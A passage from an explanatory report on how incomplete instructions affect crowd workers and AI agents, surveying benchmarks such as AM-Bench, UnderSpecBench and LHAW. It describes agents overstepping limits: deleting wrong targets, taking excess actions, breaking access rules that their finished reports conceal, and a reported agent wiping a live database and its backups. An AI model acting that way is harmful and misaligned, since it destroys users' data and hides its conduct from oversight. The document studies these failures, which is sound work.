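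### What answers to the agents' questions could recover

Nobody replied to the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask got no further. To estimate how much replies would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a clarification request with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of that task.

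| What was unclear | Runs with a question | Observed success | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint, missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

A vague goal may be worse than no goal if someone is available to answer questions. Replies would have helped most when the goal was missing, enough for those requests to do better than ones with an ambiguous goal. An agent that receives a file name and no task is fairly likely to notice the problem, whereas one asked for "a suitable summary" can start work without asking what that means.

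Replies would have helped little with missing constraints, because nothing in the request showed that something was missing and agents hardly ever asked questions. For the few runs in which an agent did ask, the estimated success rate is about 65%, so asking would have been worthwhile.

These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the reply supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. They also don't count any violation the agent committed before it asked.

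The harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, affected how often agents asked questions. On incomplete requests, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked a question in 47.3% of its runs in the NullClaw harness and 3.0% in OpenClaw. If an agent never asks questions, its model may still ask them in a different harness.

### Wrong targets and excessive actions

Guessing is more dangerous when the agent can destroy something. In 2026, an agent at the company PocketOS reportedly deleted the live database and its backups while working on a test system, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that depended on them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this incident as a reason for UnderSpecBench, which tests agents on DevOps work (building, releasing and running software).

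Ji and colleagues wrote 32 requests for each of UnderSpecBench's 69 families of tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or silencing an alert. The requests vary in how clearly they state the action, how exactly they identify the target, and whether the work is on a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would spread. A vague request may refer to "the old one" when several things are old. The agents worked without asking permission for each action, and a program then compared the system before and after. It recorded a wrong target if the agent changed something other than the intended object, and excess scope if the agent did more than the task needed.

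| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Excess scope | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex 5.1 mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex 5.1 mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 31.8% |

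A single run can have both faults. Between 27.0% and 46.3% of runs had at least one, depending on the agent. Ji and colleagues emphasize a higher range, 55.8% to 67.8%, which counts only runs in which the agent acted. DeepSeek V4 acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked, so it had both the most safe successes and the most violations. A requester who looked only at finished work would probably choose DeepSeek V4.

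Vague targets did the most harm. When the request named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes, and 9.6% hit a wrong target. With the vaguest references, 8.6% were safe successes and 75.1% hit a wrong target. As in AM-Bench, the scoring explains part of this difference, since no agent can reliably pick the intended object if the description fits several. But here the agent could see that there were several candidates, so it had a good reason to ask before acting.

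Agents were no more careful when the request described a riskier setting. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared ones. They asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently more often as the action became vaguer. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked most often at the third of four levels of vagueness in the action (63.1% of runs) and less often at the fourth (49.6%). Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives the agent a concrete question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, whereas a vague action doesn't. AM-Bench's agents asked most when the goal was missing, but some of those requests contained no task at all, which made the omission hard to overlook.

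These rates may overstate what current agents do. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex 5.1 mini are small, older models, and Ji and colleagues accept that people could disagree about the minimum necessary action in a few tasks. Even when the request named the target exactly, agents went beyond that minimum in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted.

### Reports that answer a different question

A wrong guess in a research report can be harder to spot than one that deletes something. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long answers with citations. They first collected questions that three junior researchers had asked such an agent over two weeks. The researchers had reworded each question until they were satisfied with the answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording included information missing from the first.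 The researchers had most often left out the scope of the question, such as the place or period (45% of the 176), followed by precise technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks and scored the answers against the original questions. When all of it was removed, average scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. But for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, how often a cited source supported the claim did not change significantly. Checking the citations would therefore be unlikely to reveal that a report was on the wrong subject.

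One original question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention the operation, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

The agents seldom gave any sign that something was missing. When Wen and colleagues removed all three kinds of information, the agents responded as follows, with ranges across the three benchmarks:

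| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

Some of this unawareness is excusable. One question was about how temperature affects the nets a particular fungus uses to trap prey. The shortened version, which referred only to "a fungus", is still a reasonable question, and nothing in it shows that the person had one species in mind.

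An agent that states its assumption gives the requester a chance to spot a misreading. But in three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that didn't notice the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when the question is so unclear that any guess is likely to be wrong, so the result doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm.

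The agents' guesses seem to have come from what the model learned in training, which is an agent's closest equivalent to a worker's habits. When the agents had less information, they used fewer search terms from the question and more that appeared neither in the question nor in anything they had retrieved. Wen and colleagues attribute these outside terms to the model's training.

### Gaps that finished work hides

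When an instruction leaves out the goal, the requester can usually tell that something went wrong, because the work is unfinished. In AM-Bench, 80.0% of the runs without a goal ended this way, with no limits broken. Missing context also left most of AM-Bench's tasks unfinished, but a research agent that lacks context can deliver a complete report on a neighbouring question. To notice the problem, the requester has to read the report with the original question in mind and know enough about the subject to see the difference. If an agent removes the wrong target, people find out when somebody looks for it, which may be too late.

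An agent may break a limit without it showing in the output. In one AM-Bench task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a report on a website's access logs 12 times, six times with complete instructions and six with an ambiguous constraint. All 12 reports were identical to the last character, and only the record of the agent's actions shows that it broke the access rules in five of the runs.

This affects what a requester in a hurry should write down first. Huang and colleagues recommend starting with the limits, then the goal, then the context. Although a request with no goal is useless, it makes sense to put the limits first because a requester will usually find out about an unclear goal but may never find out about an unstated limit. For work that changes or deletes things, the exact target should also go near the top, because UnderSpecBench's agents did so badly without it.

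### Whether repeated runs reveal ambiguity

Disagreement among workers can warn a requester that an item is ambiguous. Running the same agent several times might seem to offer the same warning, and AM-Bench provides some evidence because each agent attempted every request three times. Subtracting the share of groups that passed all three times from the share that passed at least once gives the share with mixed results:

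| What was unclear | Mixed completion | Mixed compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.2% | 2.4% |
| Goal, ambiguous | 29.8% | 9.3% |
| Goal, missing | 22.2% | 10.3% |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.0% | 12.8% |
| Context, missing | 27.8% | 15.7% |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Constraint, missing | 19.7% | 6.5% |

Mixed completion was more common when goals and context were unclear, but it also occurred in 17.2% of groups with complete instructions. A requester whose three runs had different outcomes therefore could not be sure that the wording was the cause. Repeated runs are probably better at revealing unclear goals than the table suggests, because the table records only whether each run passed or failed. If three runs summarize a file in three different ways and all fail, they count as agreeing, but a requester who compared the summaries would see that the request was vague.

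Comparing repeated runs of one model is a poor way to find missing limits. When the constraint was missing, all three runs broke the limits in 91.5% of groups, so a requester who took agreement as a sign of clear instructions would have been wrong. The invitations in those requests explain part of this, but the runs also share the same training and defaults. Similarly, three workers from the same country who are asked to enter a price will probably all use the same currency, even if the requester wanted a different one.

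Giving the same request to different models should come closer to consulting a varied crowd. Rewording the request may also help, since Yang and colleagues found that models' guesses about unstated requirements changed when the rest of the prompt did. Neither study tested this as a way of finding gaps, and the approach would not have helped with AM-Bench's requests with missing constraints, where none of the 20 combinations of model and harness ever succeeded. A requester who tries it should compare the agents' actions as well as their output, because agents that treated a limit differently may still submit the same report.

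## Examples: showing what is wanted

Requesters often find it easier to recognize what they want than to describe it. Examples let them include their decisions about particular items in the instructions. Wu and Quinn's experiment was too small to show whether examples help, but a much larger study of medical images gives firmer evidence.

### Words and pictures

In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 156 employees of four annotation companies and 708 Mechanical Turk workers outline the instruments in video frames of keyhole surgery. Some frames were easy, but in others the instruments were blurred, dark or crossed, or on-screen text covered part of the view. Each annotator got one of three sets of instructions. The shortest had 168 words and covered common situations. The next had 446 words and added counterexamples and uncommon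 cases, such as on-screen text. The longest had 961 words and included marked-up pictures of the same cases and some rarer ones.

Each of the five workforces outlined the same 234 frames four times with each set of instructions, producing 14,040 annotated images. Rädsch and colleagues counted an outline as a severe error if it did not overlap the instrument at all. Lengthening the instructions from 168 words to 446 barely changed the number of severe errors, with a median increase of 0.4% across the workforces. The illustrated instructions cut severe errors by a median of 33.9% compared with the 446-word version, and by at least 13.6% in every workforce. In their statistical model, the odds of a severe error with the illustrated instructions were 0.37 times the odds with the shortest ones.

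The improvement was mainly on the difficult frames. Once annotators had found an instrument, the accuracy of their outlines did not differ significantly between instructions. So the pictures seem to have helped people recognize what to outline, without making them better at outlining it.

The illustrated instructions also had more than twice as much text and covered more rare cases, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the pictures. Length alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because the first 278 extra words produced no improvement, but the information about rare cases may have contributed.

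Professionals did much better than crowd workers. With the shortest instructions, professionals at the companies made a median of 307 severe errors, while crowd workers on Mechanical Turk made 549. In the model, a professional's odds of a severe error were 0.09 times a crowd worker's under the same conditions. The pictures widened the gap, reducing severe errors by a median of 34.4% at the companies but only 13.6% on Mechanical Turk. This may be partly because each professional annotated 72 images and each crowd worker only four, so crowd workers had less reason to study 16 slides of instructions. The two groups also used different software.

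### Find, resolve, label

A requester can only illustrate the rare cases they think of. Pradhan and colleagues designed a procedure called Find-Resolve-Label, in which workers look for such cases before the labelling starts. (Sprout, another system that collects unclear items, does so during the labelling.)

In the Find step, workers read a draft question, such as "Is there a dog in this image?", and see one ambiguous example from the requester, perhaps a toy dog. They search the web for a different image for which the answer is also unclear and add a short tag naming the problem. In the Resolve step, the requester selects the images worth including and marks each yes or no. The marked images go onto the task page, and in the Label step workers use the revised page to label the whole collection.

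Workers found cases that the researchers hadn't thought of. One submitted a photograph of a Chihuahua tagged "toy dog", and the researchers learned that the term also means a small breed. Another submitted a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognized him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. When workers could see what others had already found, 93% of their 15 submissions were valid, compared with 60% from workers who searched alone. But only five of the 15 were distinct cases likely to matter in practice, compared with four from those who searched alone.

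Pradhan and colleagues then tested the examples on 40 images. They used three questions, each with two possible intents, and nine workers labelled each image. The table gives the percentage of correct labels:

| Question and intent | No examples | Random examples | Chosen images | Chosen tags | Images and tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: real dogs only | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Dog: also wolves and foxes | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
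| Fake dog: animals that resemble dogs | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Fake dog: cartoons, toys, robots, statues, objects | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
| Toy dog: children's toys | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.6 |

Averaged over the six tasks, accuracy was 72% without examples, 78% with random ones, 86% with chosen images and 89% with tags alone. The choice of examples mattered most when the requester wanted something workers wouldn't guess. When the requester was building a system to avoid animals and wanted wolves and foxes labelled as dogs, random examples lowered accuracy slightly and chosen images raised it by 19 points. Examples made little difference when the requester was looking for children's toys, because workers already guessed correctly.

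The researchers misjudged how workers would read "fake dog." They expected "an animal resembling a dog" to seem more natural to workers than "a cartoon or a statue." Without examples, however, workers were right 47.8% of the time when the intended meaning was an animal resembling a dog and 78.7% of the time when it was a cartoon or a statue.

In the task that included wolves and foxes, most workers without examples also counted stuffed toys, robots and statues as dogs, which the requester did not want. Chosen images raised accuracy from 33.3% to 100% on robots and from 22.2% to 100% on stuffed toys. No example showed a stuffed toy, so workers must have generalized from similar objects. The images helped less with the wolves and foxes, where accuracy was 37.0% without examples, 44.4% with chosen images and 74.1% with tags. A possible reason is that workers can't tell from a picture of a wolf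 which features matter, whereas a tag names the category.

With random examples, only 41.7% of the labels on this task's ambiguous images were correct, so a majority vote would usually have been wrong.

Most real batches would gain less from the procedure. More than half of the test images were ambiguous, and some came from the same kind of search that supplied the examples. The researchers also acted as the requester, so they knew exactly what they wanted.

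### Examples for a longer job

Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, tested examples on questions that typically take several web searches to answer. Workers had to give the answer and write down the steps they took. Before five test questions, they had one of four kinds of training or none:

| Training | Correct answers | Workers who finished everything | Training cost per worker |
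|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 38% | $0 |
| Solving two extra questions | 54% | 19% | $2.43 |
| Solving two, then seeing expert solutions | 51% | 19% | $2.44 |
| Reading two expert solutions | 61% | 39% | $0.20 |
| Checking two other workers' solutions | 55% | 29% | $1.00 |

Reading expert solutions gave the best results and was the cheapest training, not counting the expert's time. Its advantage over no training was statistically significant, but its advantage over checking other workers' solutions was not. Many workers quit during the longer training, and those who stayed may have been more determined. This is less of a worry for the expert solutions, because workers who read them finished at about the same rate as untrained workers.

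Workers also rated their training on a five-point scale. Those who read expert solutions gave it 4.08 for helping them understand the task, 3.64 for helping them find the right answers and 3.25 for improving their general search ability. They thought the examples were better at showing what the requester wanted than at teaching them to search.

In a second experiment, workers who checked one short and one long solution by other workers did as well as those who read expert solutions (59% in both groups). A group of 34 workers who happened to get a medium-length solution followed by a long one reached 69%, but Doroudi and colleagues selected this group afterwards, so the figure is less reliable. In the first experiment, workers who checked longer solutions did better themselves afterwards, and it did not clearly matter whether those solutions were correct. Perhaps workers mainly learned from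 the examples how thorough to be.

### What workers copy by accident

Workers also copy features of an example that the requester didn't mean to recommend. In Doroudi and colleagues' first experiment, the two expert solutions were 1,271 and 1,999 characters long. Workers who read them were told that nobody expected solutions as thorough as the expert's, but they still wrote an average of 625 characters per question, compared with 492 for untrained workers.

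Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for this kind of copying in 14 collections of test questions for language models. Crowd workers had written the questions from instructions that included examples. On average, 73% of the examples for a collection shared one pattern of wording, and so did about 61% of the workers' questions. For questions about the duration of events, all three examples began with "how long", and 88% of the workers' questions used the phrase. In another collection, variants of "what is the name" appeared in 36% of the examples but nearly 60% of the workers' questions.

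Some of this may come from the task, since "how long" is the obvious way to ask about duration. To check, Parmar and colleagues collected questions that ten graduate students wrote with and without examples. The sample was small, but the differences were large. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without, and "what is the name" appeared in 32% and 8%.

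Copying the wording does no harm if the requester wants every answer to look the same, but these requesters wanted variety. Many of the models trained on the questions did worse on questions that were worded differently. Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples, or showing each worker a different random selection from a growing pool. More examples of the same kind may not help, because the collections in which workers exaggerated the pattern had relatively many examples.

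### Few-shot prompting

Giving a language model a few examples in the prompt is called few-shot prompting. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) traces its early history. Brown and colleagues showed in 2020 that a few examples could be enough to specify a task. In 2022, Min and colleagues found that models relied mostly on the format of the examples and the set of possible answers, and less on which answer went with each item. Such a model might learn from a labelled picture of a wolf that the answer should be "yes" or "no", without learning that wolves count.

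Stronger models depend less on examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested models with and without eight worked solutions to similar problems in the prompt, and strong models mostly did as well or better without them. The worked solutions mainly set the format of the answer.

*TextReasoningBench* (2026) found that four examples helped GPT-5.2 slightly, by about 1.6% when it sorted news stories by topic and 3.9% when it looked for sarcasm. The larger gain on sarcasm would fit the idea that examples help by showing what the requester means, because people disagree more about sarcasm than about which stories are sports news. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, often gained over 10%, but on one task it did 4.3% worse, possibly because it followed the examples too closely.

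Example pictures can also help a model, as they helped the annotators of surgical images. In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), 16 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 52% to 74% on one set of questions about images of materials. For some other models, the examples may have added noise or conflicted with what the models had already learned.

### Demonstrations for agents

An example given to an agent is often a record of the whole job. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot. For each task, the agent received a description of one demonstration, with 10 to 18 images and the robot's recorded movements. It was told to adapt the procedure to what it saw. The agent succeeded in 73% of its attempts at short tasks and 27% at long ones, but these figures alone don't show how much the demonstration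 contributed. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* cites another 2026 study in which single demonstrations brought no overall gain when a language model controlled the robot directly.

One reason may be that some failures come from a lack of skill, which a demonstration does not supply. Even with a demonstration, Yao and colleagues' agent succeeded in only 11% of attempts at tasks that needed high precision and close contact with objects.

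The choice of example can affect how an agent works. *DETOUR* (2026) tested search agents that could ask a second agent questions. The researchers tried 56 different examples in the agents' instructions, one at a time, and accuracy varied considerably. Examples that showed more questions to the second agent tended to produce better results, though the effect was not always statistically significant. A requester who wants an agent to consult someone might therefore show it an example of an agent doing so.

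Examples can also get a model to use information it already has. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, gave open models a random walk through a hidden grid of fruit names, then asked which fruit lay two steps to the right of another. The models formed an internal map of the grid equally well with or without solved examples from other grids, but they relied on the map more in their answers when they had the examples. Similar examples improved results on web agent tasks. This may be why an example sometimes helps an agent whose instructions already contain everything it needs.

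There is less evidence on whether examples narrow a model's output, as they did for the workers who wrote questions. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that the fixed templates that mark conversation turns make a model's output less varied, and that even a minimal template has some effect. This is only a reason to suspect that examples do the same, since templates are not examples. *Exploring the Role of Diversity in Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that examples chosen because they are similar to the request often resemble each other and bias the model towards one topic. Someone who wants ten different ideas from an agent should probably show it varied examples or none.

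### Boundary cases or typical ones

Anthropic advises people who build agents to give the agents "diverse, canonical examples" and not "a laundry list of edge cases", as quoted in *The anatomy of effective context*. This advice is compatible with the dog experiment, in which boundary cases worked better than random examples. The workers in that experiment saw only a few boundary cases, each of which could settle a whole category, whereas Anthropic is warning against trying to list every rule.

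*Co-DETECT* (2025) describes a method that closely resembles Find-Resolve-Label, except that a model looks for the boundary cases. GPT-4.1 labels 500 to 1,000 texts and states its confidence in each label. When its confidence is low, it also proposes a rule for cases of that kind. A second model merges similar rules, and an expert decides which ones to add to the instructions. The researchers measured the effect with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of relevant items a labeller finds with the share of its finds that are correct. After one round, GPT-4.1's F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.25 for hate speech and from 0.28 to 0.30 for negative emotions. It rose from 0.03 to 0.33 for positive emotions, but mainly because the original instructions were so narrow that the model had found hardly any.

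The additions were rules for whole groups of items, like the successful tags in the dog experiment. But a model that looks for gaps can miss those it fills with a confident guess, and four of the ten people who tried *Co-DETECT* worried that it overlooked some boundary cases.

Boundary cases may also help agents learn when not to act. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) extracted rules from an agent's policy document, such as an airline's conditions for refunds, and generated customer requests that would break them. Whether the agent should grant the same cancellation request can depend on what is in the airline's database. Training on successful responses to such requests raised average progress on the airline test for all six models, by up to 42%, while training on human-written cases made three of the six worse. However, the test had only ten tasks, and training changes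 the model itself, so this is indirect evidence about examples in a prompt.

None of these studies compared typical and boundary examples in a current agent's prompt. For now, it makes sense to use a typical example to show format, length and level of detail, which the reader can copy directly, and boundary cases to show where a category ends. Briefly explaining why a boundary case falls where it does should help. For example, the requester could write "any animal a car might hit" next to the picture of a wolf.

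### What an example leaves out

Examples are a poor way to convey limits on action, because they show what someone did, not what they were forbidden to do. Suppose the researcher with the full disk shows the agent an earlier clean-up in which an assistant deleted only temporary files. The agent can't tell whether the assistant left her data alone because she had forbidden touching it or because deleting the temporary files freed enough space.

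A better example would show the assistant finding only 20 of the 50 gigabytes, leaving the old folder alone and reporting back. But she could only choose that example if she had already thought of the limit, and then she could state it in a sentence. That would probably work, since agents in AM-Bench nearly always kept to limits stated in the request.

Priorities in new situations are also hard to show with examples. From the second clean-up, an agent could infer that the data mattered more than reaching 50 gigabytes, but not what to do if the disk was about to fill up and ruin a running experiment. In the dog experiment, workers could extend the requester's decision about robots to stuffed toys because the two are alike. But on a mixed group of ambiguous images that the examples did not cover, accuracy fell from 88.9% without examples to 75.6% with chosen images. The group was small, so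 the drop may be chance, but there is no sign that the examples helped with unfamiliar cases. If the researcher knows whether she would rather lose the old folder or the running experiment, she should write that down.

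## Clarification: asking, guessing and waiting

Mechanical Turk workers who noticed a gap in the instructions could not count on an answer in time. Researchers have since tested how much a quick answer helps, first with workers and more recently with agents.

### Questions with a guess attached

*WingIt* (Manam and Quinn, 2018) is a system for requesters who write their instructions in a hurry. Workers who found a problem could either edit the instructions or ask a question, but they had to propose an answer to any question they asked. Both the edits and the proposed answers were guesses at what the requester meant, and the requester could confirm a correct guess with one click.

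The tasks were web searches, such as finding a film's release date. Manam and Quinn wrote 34 of them and planted 65 ambiguities, using a classification based on where the problem lies:

| Part of the task | Kinds of problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input: what the worker starts from | An unclear, misspelled or wrong item, or missing units | The release date of "Harry Potter", which is a series of films |
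| Process: how to do the work | Missing or wrong steps, or wording that workers can't follow | A request for a professor's h-index (a citation measure) that doesn't explain how to find it |
| Output: what to hand in | Several possible answers or none, or unstated units, format or precision | The cost of attending a university that charges in-state and out-of-state students differently |

Unlike AM-Bench's categories, these don't cover limits on what the worker may do, presumably because someone looking up a release date can't do much damage.

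Manam and Quinn randomly assigned 304 workers to five groups. One group had no way to ask, two could ask questions, and two could edit. In each pair, one group waited for the requester, who promised to respond within three minutes, while the other continued as if its guess were right. Later workers on the same task saw the earlier questions or edits. Each task paid $0.40, with a bonus of $0.10 for a correct guess and $0.05 for a wrong one.

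| Group | Correct answers | Ambiguities guessed correctly, out of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked and waited | 62.75% | 25 |
| Edited and waited | 63.73% | 24 |
| Asked and went on | 41.18% | 13 |
| Edited and went on | 40.20% | 10 |
| No way to ask | 39.22% | |

Asking a question made no significant difference unless someone answered it. According to Manam and Quinn, workers noticed most of the ambiguities but often guessed wrong. For example, some gave the Indonesian release date of *Power Rangers* when the task asked for the American one, perhaps because Google displayed the Indonesian date above the search results. In the groups that went on, wrong guesses also misled later workers, which seems to have cancelled the benefit of the right guesses.

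It's less clear why the groups that waited also guessed better, since they had to guess before they got a reply. They did ask or edit more often (2.68 times on average, compared with 1.94). They may also have learned from corrections to earlier guesses what this requester tended to want.

Manam and Quinn write that waiting produced 2.5 times more accurate results, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 41% to 63%, which is 1.55 times as many correct answers. The odds, meaning correct answers divided by wrong ones, rose from 0.69 to 1.72, a factor of 2.5.

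The researchers also played the requester. They had planted the ambiguities, so they knew how to resolve them and were ready to reply. A real requester might be in a meeting or might never have thought about the question. Even with the researchers as ideal requesters, more than a third of the answers were wrong.

Questions and edits led to about the same accuracy. Editing was faster, with a median of 139.5 seconds compared with 191.5 for questions, but workers also used it to rephrase sentences and fix grammar, so the requester had more to check.

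### Questions about a draft

Requesters may have to explain a lot of context for a writing task. *Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks* (Salehi, Teevan et al., 2017) compared several ways of getting this information from the requester in small, structured steps. For an early draft, asking what the biggest problem was took little effort and was valuable. Later on, it was more useful to have the requester highlight the text that needed improving.

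1cademy's *Study 1* (2021), a page of student notes on the paper, reports that the researchers tried five methods on 66 mediocre paragraphs. The methods helped most with weak and average paragraphs and could be counterproductive with good ones. Further notes, 1cademy's *Practical implications* (2021), explain that highlights and specific questions did least for weak paragraphs because they were tied to the existing text. Requesters who could comment freely often made small corrections without mentioning the main problem.

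According to 1cademy's *Result*, researchers who used the resulting system spent an average of 10.6 minutes on it and rated its mental demand at 3.2 out of 5. They found that the finished paragraph had the content they would have written, but not the style. Ten minutes is a lot for one paragraph, though it might be reasonable for a long job. The effort of answering a question didn't always match the value of the answer, so it makes sense to start with a question that is easy to answer and could change the whole draft.

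### When a question is worth asking

Whether a worker should ask depends on the probability that their best guess is wrong (*p*), the harm from acting on a wrong guess (*L*), and the burden of interrupting the requester (*C*). Guessing causes *p* × *L* of harm on average. Assuming that the reply settles the matter, the worker should ask when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a fuller version of this comparison for AI assistants and relates it to a common alternative, asking whatever reduces uncertainty most. The two are equivalent if asking has no downside and the only aim is certainty. But an agent may be equally unsure what to call a new folder and whether to delete an old one, and a wrong guess about the deletion could do far more harm.

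In WingIt, workers in the groups that waited took a median of 173 seconds, compared with 136 for the others, and waiting raised accuracy by about 22.5 percentage points. Roughly, if 100 workers wait, they take 3,700 extra seconds and produce 22.5 more correct answers, or about 165 seconds of worker time for each additional correct answer. At $0.40 for 136 seconds of work, each one costs about 48 cents. Waiting is worthwhile if the requester would pay more than that to have one more release date right.

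This estimate is rough. It uses the difference between two medians, which could be far from the average extra time if a few workers were very slow. It also leaves out the bonuses and the requester's time, which may well be the most expensive part. But later workers could also use each answer, so the cost per item would be much lower in a batch of thousands.

In the researcher's case, the agent has found 20 of the 50 gigabytes she wants and is considering deleting the old folder. Suppose it is 95% sure that she doesn't need the folder, repeating the measurements would take her 500 hours, and answering a question would take five minutes. Deleting the folder without asking would lose her 25 hours on average (5% of 500), so the agent should ask. Guessing would be better only if the chance of a mistake were below 1 in 6,000. Even if she is asleep and the job has to wait eight hours, asking still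 loses less time on average, and the agent can delete the temporary files in the meantime.

If the measurements recorded an eclipse, for example, nobody could repeat them, and the loss would be hard to quantify. It would then make more sense for her to forbid the deletion than to rely on the agent's calculation.

The answer changes if the mistake can be undone. If she could restore the folder from a backup in two minutes, a five-minute interruption would not be worthwhile even if the guess were certain to be wrong. An unsure agent can sometimes make its action reversible, for example by moving the folder to another disk. Similarly, WingIt's workers could continue without a reply because a requester who disagreed with a guess could throw away the answers based on it.

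Estimating *p* is the hardest part of the rule for an agent. An agent that hasn't noticed a gap behaves as if *p* were zero, so it won't ask no matter how much is at stake.

### Agents that can ask

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested in *LHAW* how much agents gain from being able to ask for clarification. They took requests from three benchmarks and had a language model remove one or two details from each, such as a file name or a threshold. They then ran agents on the shortened requests to see whether the missing details mattered. This produced 285 incomplete requests, some of which agents could handle without help.

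Agents attempted each request three times without asking and three times with a tool for asking the user. A language model that knew the missing details played the user. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded at least once in three attempts on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark about choosing and using online tools:

| Model | Complete request | Incomplete, couldn't ask | Incomplete, could ask | Attempts with a question |
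|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Three models scored perfectly on the complete requests because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that those three had solved. Letting the models ask questions recovered roughly half of the performance they lost when details were missing, although the simulated user would have supplied every missing detail if asked.

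The results differed for other kinds of work. On office tasks in a simulated software company, asking added only 4 to 7 points. On code repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its code repair attempts, and its success rate stayed at 79%. Sonnet had asked in 73% of attempts on MCP-Atlas, so a model that often asks about one kind of work may rarely ask about another.

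Replacing a detail with a vague phrase did more harm than deleting it. In a separate check on office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of requests with deleted details and 19.2% of requests with vague phrases. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents are less likely to notice a missing detail when a vague phrase takes its place, which fits AM-Bench's results for ambiguous and missing goals.

Questions also helped with missing constraints, adding 29 to 45 points on MCP-Atlas. In AM-Bench, however, Huang and colleagues estimated that replies would leave most constraint violations in place. A constraint in LHAW is often something the agent needs in order to finish, such as the definition of a "top" customer, whereas in AM-Bench it is a limit on what the agent may touch. An agent is probably more likely to ask about a rule it can't finish without than about one that would only restrict it.

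Pu and colleagues also tried changing what the agent knew about the user's time. They added a note to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions and counted its questions over 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas. The gain is the increase in average progress on the task, compared with not being able to ask:

| Note about the user | Questions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
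| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting with the agent and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

A sentence about availability is therefore an easy way to tell an agent how disruptive an interruption would be. The agent asked 80 more questions when told the user was waiting than when given no note, but these added only 2.3 points, so most of them were probably about things the agent could have worked out or that didn't matter. The agent's questions did focus to some extent on the important gaps. It asked most about requests that agents couldn't complete without the missing detail and least about those they could.

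### How long an answer stays useful

The cost of a wrong guess usually grows as the agent builds on it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this with 84 of LHAW's requests. They supplied the missing detail at a fixed point in the run, whether or not the agent would have asked. On MCP-Atlas, the agents succeeded at least once in three attempts as follows:

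| When the detail arrived | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
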